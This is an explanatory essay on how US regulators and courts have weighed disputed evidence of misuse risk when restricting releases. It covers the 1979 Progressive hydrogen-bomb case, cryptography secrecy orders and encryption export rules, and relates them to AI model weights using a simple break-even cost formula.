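# How regulators weigh disputed evidence of risk when restricting dual-use releases, from encryption to AI model weights

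## What regulators must decide when evidence of uplift is disputed

Since the 1970s, governments have several times had to decide whether to let someone publish, export or post an item when some officials feared misuse and the specialists who knew the item best disagreed about how much it would help others do serious harm. The items have included a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, encryption programs, research on dangerous viruses, tools for breaking into computers, files for printing guns and, since 2023, AI model weights. Officials have faced much the same decision each time. Sometimes the evidence needed to settle the disagreement could only come from watching what people did after the release.

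An item is *dual-use* if it is useful both for legitimate purposes and for causing serious harm. Ammonium nitrate, for example, has been used both as a fertilizer and in truck bombs. Because so many things are dual-use, the label does little to settle whether to restrict an item, and the argument soon turns to *uplift*, which is how much more able someone is to cause harm with the item than without it. A lock-picking manual gives a burglar uplift if it lets him open doors he couldn't open before, but it gives none to a crooked locksmith who already knows how to pick locks. An estimate of uplift is therefore of little use unless it specifies who would have the item.

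*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what available alternatives already make possible. If the town library already lends three lock-picking manuals, a fourth adds almost no risk. But if officials compare each release only with the one before it, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved. *Foreign availability* means that people can get an equivalent item from sources outside the regulator's reach, as when one town bans fireworks and the next town sells them. A *proxy threshold* is a measurable quantity used as the legal trigger in place of a direct measure of risk. Drink-driving law uses blood alcohol this way, although it is an imperfect measure of how badly someone drives. For encryption the proxy has been key length, and for AI models it has been the amount of computing used in training.

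### Three disputes that look like one

People who say that a release is dangerous, or that the danger is hype, may be talking about whether the item works as claimed, whether it adds anything to what attackers already have, or whether a restriction would prevent the harm. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A program for breaking into computers may work perfectly and add nothing, because criminals have been trading a better one for a year. A new laboratory method may add a great deal, yet a ban on publishing it may achieve nothing, because a group abroad will publish the same method next month.

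These questions also require different evidence. An engineer can find out whether a program works by running it. Finding out what it adds requires comparing people who have it with similar people who have only the alternatives. Whether a restriction would work depends on smuggling, copying, foreign competitors and enforcement, and the engineer may know no more about these than anyone else. Expertise on one of these questions does not make someone an authority on the others, although people tend to treat it that way in public argument.

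US export rules contain an unusually explicit procedure for one part of the last question. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of dual-use items, sets out four criteria for foreign availability in its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The country must in fact be able to get the item, the source must be outside the United States, the quality must be comparable, and the quantity must be large enough to make the US control ineffective. These criteria were plainly written with machines in mind. The quantity test is almost irrelevant to software, since one copy can become any number of copies.

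### Who has to prove what, and how well

Regulators often have to decide while the evidence is still disputed. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The prosecution bears it in a criminal trial, and the learner bears it in a driving test. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win, and it ranges from "beyond reasonable doubt" down to reasonable suspicion.

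When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides the outcome. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be warranted. Developers remained free to release model weights. If the law had required them to show safety first, the same finding would have stopped them.

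The Secretary of Commerce or a technical advisory committee can start the foreign-availability procedure, but an exporter must file a claim with "reasonable evidence", which BIS defines as relevant and credible information. "Reliable evidence" must also be dependable. BIS acts on the claim only if it thinks it has enough evidence to believe that foreign availability may exist. Even if an exporter proves foreign availability, the President may keep the control in place on national security grounds, but must negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to end the supply. The procedure rests on a 1979 export statute that Congress largely repealed in 2018, though the procedure was still in the regulations in June 2026.

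Any rule about the burden of proof trades the risk of restricting something harmless against the risk of allowing the release of something harmful. If a release causes harm, the press may name the agency that allowed it. Restricting something harmless mostly prevents research and products, and those losses are hard to see. Attacks that a restriction prevented are just as hard to see, so neither supporters nor opponents of restriction have much of a record to learn from.

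### The break-even rule

A simple piece of arithmetic shows how the disputes fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the item gives real uplift, *H* the harm that would follow if it does, *m* the share of that harm a restriction would prevent, and *B* the benefit lost by restricting. The expected harm that a restriction avoids is *p* × *m* × *H*, so an official who cares only about expected cost should restrict if

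*p* × *m* × *H* > *B*

In an invented example, the harm is $10 billion and the lost benefit is $200 million. If a restriction would prevent half the harm (*m* = 0.5), the expected harm prevented equals the lost benefit at *p* = 4%. If it would prevent only a twentieth (*m* = 0.05), the two are equal at *p* = 40%.

Two officials can therefore agree about the danger, both putting *p* at 10%, and still reach opposite decisions because only one thinks the restriction would hold. Even a large disagreement about the danger may not change the decision. With *m* at 0.5, if one expert says 8% and another says 60%, both estimates are above the break-even point, so the official does not need to find out which is right.

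The rule also makes it easier to see when an official has counted one fact twice, which is a common mistake. If an equivalent item is already on sale abroad, an official might lower *p* because the release adds little to what attackers can get, and then also lower *m* because attackers would go around the restriction. It is cleaner to use *p* for what exists today and *m* for what would happen after a restriction, such as theft, leaks or a foreign rival catching up.

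These numbers have to be estimated, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do so for AI. Analysts first estimate a baseline, the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how far a given result on a capability test should shift each factor in the model, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. Finally, they draw repeatedly from the experts' ranges of uncertainty and combine the draws into a distribution for the overall risk. The result still depends on expert opinion, but a reader can see which opinions determine it.

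Congress has written something close to *m* and *B* into export law. The policy section of the 2018 act permits controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy and only to the extent necessary. It also states that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items widely available abroad. A separate section of the U.S. Code requires officials, before controlling an "emerging" technology, to consider its development in other countries, the effect of a control on its development at home, and how well the control would limit its spread. Neither section sets a value for *p* or any other measure of how probable the harm must be.

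### Why a release that nobody can undo is different

Regulators can lift a restriction next year, although a year's benefits will have been lost, but they cannot recall some releases. The rule so far omits this difference because it assumes a single decision based on the evidence available at the time.

AI models show the contrast. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who holds them can run and alter the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the same 2024 report, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in control of the copies. Under *hosted access*, people use a model through its developer's servers without receiving the weights, and the developer can cut them off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026)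 point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They write for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models, and they conclude that precautions should begin at a lower capability level for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

After an irreversible release, *m* falls sharply because a restriction can no longer prevent much. Waiting therefore has a value of its own. With the same invented figures, *p* at 10% and *m* at 0.5, suppose the regulator has a third option, a perfect test that reveals whether the uplift is real and costs $50 million in delay.

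| Choice | Cost if there is no real uplift (90%) | Cost if there is (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | nothing | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Restrict now | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Test, then decide | $50 million | $250 million | $70 million |

The table includes only avoidable harm. The other half of the $10 billion in harm would happen whatever the official did, so it cannot affect the choice.

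Restricting immediately is better than releasing immediately, as the break-even rule implies, but testing first is much better than either. With these figures, testing remains the best option for any *p* between about 1% and 75%. It is worth the delay because a release cannot be reversed. If officials could recall the item after only a twentieth of the avoidable harm had occurred, releasing now would have an expected cost of at most $45 million ($25 million in harm and up to $20 million in benefits lost after the recall), and the test would no longer be worth the delay.

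Waiting is also the worse choice if the restriction would barely work. With *m* back at 0.05, releasing now costs $50 million, while testing first costs $70 million. The fact that a release can't be undone is therefore a reason to wait only if the restriction would hold after a positive test.

Real tests also make errors. If this one missed a fifth of the dangerous items and wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless ones, the expected cost of testing first would rise from $70 million to $184 million, eliminating nearly all of its advantage over restricting outright. Most of the increase comes from the missed items, each of which costs $5 billion. Regulators may also have no test to run before they decide. NTIA observed that most research on what AI models can do uses models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its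 release.

A harder problem is that some of the quantities have no agreed dollar value. Economists do put a value on deaths, but the two sides of these disputes would not agree on a dollar figure for a pandemic, or for a government's power to decide what its scientists may print. When *H* is very large, the formula will also justify almost any restriction. If *H* is $10 trillion, the break-even *p* at *m* = 0.5 falls to 0.004%, or one in 25,000, and no expert can tell that probability from one ten times smaller. Combining *B* and *H* in one formula also hides the fact that the people who bear *B* are usually not the people who would suffer *H*. The arithmetic is most useful for showing which disagreement matters in a given case.

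### The American legal minimum

The United States ordinarily restricts dual-use exports through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything in the United States, American-origin items anywhere in the world, and certain foreign products made with American parts or technology. An item that is "subject to the EAR" is within BIS's jurisdiction but does not necessarily need a licence. The exporter next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where entries often depend on proxy thresholds. Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on the item's classification, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

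If an export needs a licence and no exception applies, the exporter asks BIS for one, and other departments take part in the decision. Agencies that disagree can take the matter to an interagency committee, which the U.S. Code allows to settle disputes over emerging technology by majority vote. The burden has shifted to the applicant, who cannot export the item without approval. Adding a new technology to the controls takes longer because the process includes a public comment period. However, officials may rely on classified information and may impose an interim control by informing a particular company that it needs a licence.

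Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside export regulations once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it further, and posting it on a public website is enough. A firm may therefore need a licence to send a program to one customer abroad but not to publish it for everyone. Officials who want to control something published must first write an exception, and the current text has one for certain encryption software and one for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

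A related exclusion covers fundamental research intended for publication. If researchers decide to withhold a result, for example because it looks dangerous, it becomes subject to the EAR, which would not have applied if they had published it.

An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. It does not cover releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, staff guidance from a national laboratory in California, explains that reading a specification or discussing it can be a release. The rule treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in Seattle who shows controlled source code to a colleague on a work visa may need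 a licence. University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes that the rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States or certain protected persons, such as refugees.

Someone who thinks BIS has misjudged the evidence has little recourse in court. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a judge set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks adequate evidence. The 2018 act exempts export control from those provisions, as the 1979 statute had already done for judicial review. That leaves a claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), the federal appeals court in Washington applied that test to a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department had accused the company of using forced labour, which it denied, and put it on the Entity List, which generally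 bars listed foreign parties from receiving American exports.

To win, the company had to show that the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The same court had refused to relax this long-standing test eleven days earlier, in a case brought by FedEx, and Katsas called the company's attempt to meet it "a Hail Mary pass". The department's own regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" before it lists anyone, and the company argued that there were none. The court declined to weigh the factual support because doing so would restore the review that Congress had removed. Moloney (2025) wants to protect the bureau's authority but complains that its listings often lack transparency and take too long.

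Exporters can still bring constitutional claims, and a *prior restraint*, an order that stops publication before it happens, must meet a far more demanding test under the First Amendment. Without a constitutional claim, an exporter who disputes the government's estimate of uplift must persuade officials within the executive branch.

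## The hydrogen bomb article and the first cryptography papers, 1977–1985

American courts almost never grant a prior restraint, but in March 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, not to publish an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer whose only degree was in economics, had pieced the design together. He argued that citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the manuscript's technical accuracy. Officials said much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

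The Atomic Energy Act gave the government broad power to restrict information about nuclear weapons. It covers "Restricted Data", which includes all data on the design of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified, and prohibits anyone from disclosing it with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that the government's theory did not require it to show that anyone had ever classified Morland's information or leaked it, so the restrictions could cover ideas a private citizen had worked out independently. Most technology had no such rule. Cinquegrana and Shepherd (1984), in *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information*, noted that the government applied the main export laws only to information close to a practical product, while the Atomic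 Energy Act also reached basic research.

### What the article would add to a weapons programme

Both sides filed sworn statements, mostly from physicists, and The Progressive printed extracts from them in May 1979. The government's witnesses said the article explained, correctly and in one place, principles that no public source had explained. They argued that a country that already had fission bombs could therefore build hydrogen bombs sooner. One witness noted that the existing hydrogen-bomb powers had taken two to nine years to move from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs. Another official admitted that he had no scientific training and was relying on the other statements, so his warning supported the government's case but added no evidence.

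The defence's physicists answered that another competent physicist could reach the same conclusions from published work, in hours rather than years by one estimate. They pointed in particular to an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. They also said the disputed article left out the calculations and knowledge of materials that a weapons programme would need.

Five of these physicists could not legally read the article they were testifying about. The Justice Department had denied three of them security clearances before the hearing, and the other two had declined on principle to be cleared. One defence witness argued that people with clearances are poor judges of what outsiders can deduce, because they work with the secret material every day. That worry is reasonable, but it isn't clear which side it helps, because a secret usually seems easier to deduce once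 you know it, and some of the defence's own witnesses worked at weapons laboratories.

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, was the government's most prominent scientific witness. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, testified for the defence. The two men argued by letter from April to July 1979. Theirs was the most useful exchange, but it never reached the judge. Morland (2002) later published the letters in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*.

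Kidder sent Bethe a set of published articles, most of them prompted by a Soviet physicist's talk in 1976, and claimed that together they revealed the secret. Bethe replied that none of them did so alone, and that a reader would have to be very astute to combine them. Kidder then wrote that their real disagreement was about who would be reading. He assumed that any government serious about hydrogen bombs would set up a competent team to search the literature systematically, and he put the chance that such a team would miss the articles, or fail to understand them, at "nil". Bethe agreed that they had different readers in mind. He was thinking of countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists "may not be quite good enough" to find the main idea themselves. He added that an easy way to make a hydrogen bomb might tempt a government that had decided against nuclear weapons altogether.

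Bethe's best evidence was France, which he said had taken ten years to get from its first fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb despite having excellent physicists. (The gap was actually about eight years, from 1960 to 1968.) Kidder answered that other technological, scientific or political factors could have caused the delay, and that France had no Soviet disclosure to learn from. He also thought that needing a long series of nuclear tests, and the sanctions that might follow, would deter governments far more than a missing idea. Bethe accepted that the obstacles were large but wanted to keep secrecy as a first line of defence. In a last handwritten note, three sentences long, he told Kidder that Kidder was right about two of the articles and wrong about France. Kidder took this as a concession on the main point, though such a short note gives that reading limited support.

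### How the judge weighed an uncertain catastrophe

Two Supreme Court decisions governed the case. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) made prior restraints unconstitutional in nearly all circumstances but left a narrow exception for matters such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971) the Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. The government therefore bore a very heavy burden of proof.

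In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, District Judge Warren (1979) found that the government had met its burden. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which he described as history between three and twenty years old whose publication threatened little more than embarrassment. He also noted that the Pentagon Papers case had involved no specific statute. He considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only produce more opinions.

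Judge Warren cautiously sided with Bethe on the facts. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but that it "could possibly" let a medium-sized country move faster by helping it avoid blind alleys. He was struck that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. That suggests the bomb was hard to build, but it doesn't show whether the other countries lacked the idea, the factories or the will. Kidder found the same weakness in the French example.

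Warren decided the case by comparing two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would infringe the First Amendment, but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk". He also thought that the restraint would deprive the public of little, because people could debate nuclear policy without the technical passages.

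Under the break-even rule, *H* was close to infinite and *B* was small, so almost any *p* would justify restriction, and Warren never estimated one. Without an estimate, he shifted from writing in the opinion that publication "could" speed up another country's programme to stating in his formal findings that it "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Stewart's standard required something like the second statement, but the evidence supported only the first. A judge who believes that one error could end civilisation may be right to restrain publication on a "could", but doing so lowers the standard of proof.

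Warren offered mediation before a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists. The parties did not agree to it, and he issued the injunction on March 26.

### Library shelves and a letter from California

The defence soon had better evidence in two government reports on hydrogen bombs, which had been on open shelves in the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government had called the essential secret. The magazine asked the judge to lift the injunction.

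Warren refused in June. Officials had removed the reports as soon as they discovered the error, and he ruled that a mistaken release did not legally put them in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them. He found the newspaper and magazine articles published since March too vague or speculative to count. The ruling on the library reports is hard to reconcile with the burden of proof, because it counted uncertainty against the magazine. Nobody knew whether the secret had already reached other countries, which was close to the central question.

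The lawsuit itself spread information. Kidder had warned Bethe that the government's public affidavits confirmed that an amateur had got the answer right. Four scientists at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, including Postol and Marsh, complained in a letter that the government had identified the nature of the design during the proceedings. Officials classified the letter, but several student newspapers printed it.

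Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons, then wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley on Saturday, September 15. The next day, a newspaper in Madison published the letter. Gillette reported that it went well beyond any earlier public disclosure, although it gave few engineering details.

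On Monday the government dropped its suit. According to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979), a Justice Department spokesman said that the letter had exposed the three concepts the department was trying to protect, and that the United States had been injured. The appeals court dismissed the appeal on October 1 without deciding whether Warren was right, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn.

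The injunction had lasted less than six months. Warren had considered *p* and *H* at length but had said little about *m*, the share of the harm that a restraint would prevent. *m* turned out to be small. It is harder to say whether publication did any harm. India claimed a hydrogen-bomb test in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, and no public evidence connects either programme to Morland or Hansen. That fits Kidder's view that the idea was never the main obstacle, but a government that had learned something from their writing would have no reason to disclose it.

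### Cryptography without a judge

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, faced a similar problem with less legal authority. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. They had worked without access to classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal agency history declassified in 2009.

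In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers. He warned that articles and conference talks on encryption might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on exporting weapons. The NSA denied prompting the letter, and the National Academies report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the warning as unofficial. Even so, participants in a conference at Cornell that autumn said that several young researchers had decided not to present their own papers. Hellman had tenure and expected Stanford to defend him in court, but a student looking for a first job could not risk years of litigation.

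The threat was legally weaker than it looked. In 1978 the Justice Department advised Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, that applying the arms rules to privately developed cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The memorandum appears in the U.S. Congress's *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*. The State Department left the rules in place, and Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged their constitutionality in court in the 1990s.

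Inventors had less protection than authors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must impose a secrecy order on a patent application when a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. According to a report to the U.S. Congress, between 4,100 and 5,100 such orders were in force at any time over the two decades after 1958. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed two orders on people outside the defence industry: George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai and three partners, who had invented a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios. Time magazine put the scrambler's price at about $100, far below that of its competitors.

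Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed his invention. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) records that the Patent Office did not justify the order or say how long it would last or whether he could appeal. After public protests, the government withdrew the order in June.

NSA experts had disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler. Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) drew attention to an internal history of the dispute. It records that neither the research directorate nor the directorate responsible for protecting American communications wanted to classify the device, which one senior official described as a sophisticated use of well-known techniques. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, chose to "err on the side of national security" and requested the order. Senator Warren Magnuson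 asked for a hearing at which the inventors could rebut the agency's conclusions, but they never got one. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the NSA announced in October that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived," and the order ended. The case had drawn publicity by then, but the agency did not explain what else had changed.

Inman then made his case in public, which no NSA director had done before. In a speech in January 1979, he warned that unrestricted discussion of cryptography could seriously damage the government's ability to read foreign communications and protect its own. A published method might lead a foreign government to replace a code that the NSA was reading, or help it attack an American one. Both are plausible, but Inman gave no example of a paper that had done either. He could hardly have given one, since naming a paper that had lost the agency a source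 would tell other governments which codes it could break. Outsiders could not tell a well-founded warning from an exaggerated one, and the split over Nicolai's scrambler shows that insiders sometimes had the same difficulty.

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, made up of mathematicians, computer scientists and an NSA lawyer. In 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could take the dispute to an advisory committee, but nobody would have to comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the agency had not shown a need for any restraint and that review would drive researchers out of the field. Some authors did submit papers. The arrangement let the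 NSA try to persuade authors privately without first proving a risk, but the burden of proof stayed with the agency if persuasion failed.

### The Corson panel and NSDD-189

By 1982 the argument had spread from cryptography to the rest of science. Officials believed that the Soviet Union was systematically acquiring American technology. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists that Congress might impose harsher controls if they did not accept voluntary ones. The National Academies appointed a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to examine how much open research contributed to the Soviet acquisitions.

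Unlike Davida and Nicolai, Corson's panel had access to classified intelligence briefings. It concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of militarily useful technology, mostly through espionage, illegal shipments and purchases of equipment, and very little through universities and open publication. According to a later National Academies summary, the panel also judged that policies of "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security. This made part of *B* a security concern, like *H*, so officials were less likely to ignore it.

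The panel recommended no restrictions on most university research and classification for the small part that clearly needed it. For a grey area in between, it would allow limited controls only if a technology met all four of these conditions:

- The field is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- The technology has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques.
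- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The third condition tests for uplift to a specified adversary, and the fourth tests for foreign availability. An official who wanted controls would have to satisfy both. Nicolai's scrambler would probably have failed the fourth, because it was built from techniques that NSA staff considered well known.

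President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, adopted a simpler rule. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. Results were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it, and agencies were to consider whether to do so before awarding the money. The directive created no category between classified and unrestricted research, so an official who feared a result had to justify classifying it under the existing rules or let the researchers publish.

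The directive exempted restrictions that statutes already imposed, including those in the arms export laws. The State Department continued to treat encryption software as a munition.

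## Encryption export rules, 1991–2000

American law treated encryption as a weapon, but few people noticed until personal computers spread its use well beyond armies, embassies and banks. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let anyone encrypt email. Other people posted it on the internet, where foreigners could copy it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years on the theory that this was an unlicensed arms export, then dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why.

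Under the arms rules, exporting almost any product that kept data secret required a State Department licence. Software companies wanted to sell the same program everywhere, and in 1992 the government agreed to move mass-market programs to the Commerce Department's more lenient list after a short review if they used one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a key of no more than 40 bits. Banks could usually get licences for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher the government had adopted in the 1970s for its own unclassified data, but most other foreign buyers could not get it from American firms. Americans could use any encryption at home, but the National Academies found that many companies weakened their domestic products too, because they were writing for a world market.

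### What each added bit does

A key is a string of binary digits, and a *brute-force search* tries one key after another until the message makes sense. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and on average the searcher finds the right one halfway through. A machine that tests *r* keys per second therefore needs, on average,

2^(*n* − 1) ÷ *r* seconds

Each bit added to a key doubles the time a brute-force search takes, so going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies it by 65,536. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) priced a programmable chip that tested 30 million keys per second at $200. At that rate, the chip would find a 40-bit key in about five hours on average, a 56-bit key in 38 years, and a 128-bit key in about 2 × 10^23 years.

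Key length was a convenient proxy threshold because an official could read it off a product's specification without predicting who would buy the product or what they would hide with it. It also corresponded roughly to how much work it would take to read a message, which was what the NSA cared about. The government never explained publicly why it had chosen 40 bits.

Key length was still a crude measure of security. It sets only an upper limit on a product's strength, and a program that leaves the key unprotected on the disk is weak at any key length. Users could get around the limit by encrypting a message several times with different keys. Computing also kept getting cheaper, so a limit that stayed at 40 bits allowed less protection every year. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so companies saved almost nothing by using short keys.

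### A committee that saw the secrets

The government mainly argued that strong encryption would prevent its police and intelligence agencies from monitoring communications. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate committee that widespread encryption without a spare key for the authorities would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism". Much of the intelligence agencies' case was secret, and officials often told critics that they would agree if they knew what the government knew.

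In November 1993 Congress asked for an independent study and ordered the NSA to cooperate with it. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, appointed a committee of 16, including a former attorney general, a retired NSA official and Martin Hellman. Thirteen members received security clearances and heard classified briefings. The committee published its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (CRISIS), in 1996.

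The 13 cleared members agreed that the country could debate encryption policy without classified information. An official making an immediate decision about a particular country would need the classified details, but people debating general policy needed to know only that some countries are hostile and that the United States reads some of their messages.

The committee admitted that it couldn't tell whether an agency had held something back. It doubted that any had, because several members already knew the agencies' classified work and heard nothing that contradicted their experience, and because the agencies had every incentive to present their best evidence. The committee also accepted that some secrecy was justified and, unlike Inman in 1979, gave an example of the harm disclosure can do. After press reports in 1986 that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about a bombing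 in Berlin, Libya changed its codes and bought advanced equipment from a Swiss firm.

None of this showed that officials were exaggerating the danger, which the National Academies committee explained more clearly in public than the agencies had. Much intelligence came from sifting huge volumes of unencrypted traffic for the few messages that mattered. If most of that traffic were encrypted, even with 40-bit keys, the sifting would become far harder. Moving from 40 bits to 56 would make it only a little harder still, though agencies would be less likely to read a message once they had picked it out. Many of the foreigners the agencies most wanted to watch would not have bought American encryption anyway.

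The export rules made sense even though a terrorist could download PGP, because they could delay the day when ordinary software encrypted everything automatically. The share of the harm that a restriction would prevent, *m*, was close to zero for terrorists, but for bulk traffic it may have been substantial for several years. Critics who pointed to PGP were right about terrorists but had not answered the argument for delaying automatic encryption of everyone else's traffic.

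The committee concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that its spread was inevitable in the long run. Encryption would also protect banks, power grids and companies from foreign spies, so security was a reason both to allow it and to restrict it. The committee still recommended keeping some controls to "buy time" for the agencies. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily if they gave the government full technical specifications, and to sell stronger products to approved firms that agreed to hand over decrypted data on a lawful request.

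Outsiders still had no estimate of how much intelligence the country would lose. The committee had told them they did not need one, which is true only if relaxing the rules would be justified across a wide range of possible losses. Its members evidently thought it would be, but they did not say how large a loss would have changed their minds.

### Counting the criminals who encrypted

Outsiders could examine the police evidence more easily, once somebody had collected it. The Clinton administration had repeatedly warned about criminals using encryption but would not list the cases. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who had defended government policy, and William Baugh, a former FBI official, searched for those cases.

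Denning and Baugh (1997) report in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that they emailed a questionnaire to two mailing lists, one for computer crime investigators and one for intelligence specialists, and to many individuals, some of whom forwarded it. They also asked investigators at an FBI conference and talked informally to people they knew. They did not try to survey every police force, and they collected no information on national security cases because those were classified.

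They heard of a few investigations that encryption had derailed, including two thefts of intellectual property and one counterfeiting case. The FBI had reported that encryption frustrated 5 wiretaps in 1995 and 12 in 1996. (American courts authorised about 1,150 criminal wiretaps in 1996.) In most cases they heard about, encryption had not stopped the investigation. Police persuaded the suspect to give up the key, found it on a disk, guessed the password, or had enough other evidence to convict. Breaking the encryption could still take months or years, and in a few cases it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

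Denning and Baugh based their estimate of the total number of encryption cases on figures from an FBI forensic team, which had found encryption in 5–6% of its 2,000 computer cases in 1996. The team had counted the cases at headquarters and estimated those in the field offices. Denning and Baugh applied the 5% figure to an estimate of all computer forensics cases and arrived at 250–500 encryption cases in the United States and 500–1,000 worldwide, growing by 50–100% a year. At those rates, the American figure would grow to between about 1,300 and 8,000 in four years.

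These numbers are for cases in which the police encountered encryption, which is much less alarming than losing a case. The sample may also have been biased. Investigators who had a story about encryption had more reason to answer the questionnaire, which would exaggerate the problem. But an investigation that never began because nobody could read the first message would not be counted. The study doesn't show which error was larger.

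Denning and Baugh still thought that a serious threat was coming. A company that recovered data for the police told them that it succeeded with 80–85% of popular commercial programs, and that 90% of the systems it broke had failed somewhere other than in the encryption itself. They expected the company's success rate to fall as better encryption was built into standard software, because criminals would then use it without any effort. The forecast was reasonable and matched the National Academies committee's concern about ordinary software, but their case counts could not confirm it. Many people had expected Denning's report to call for tighter restrictions, but she stepped back from her earlier position, and gathering the evidence seems to have changed her mind.

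### Whether foreign products were as good

American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign firms with stronger encryption, and that the rule therefore protected nothing. In late 1994 the White House ordered the Commerce Department and the NSA to investigate. They finished their report in July 1995 and released a declassified version the following January. Reinsch (1996) described the method in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, his testimony as under secretary of commerce. Commerce gathered market information through 31 embassies and sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies. NSA codebreakers examined 28 foreign programs.

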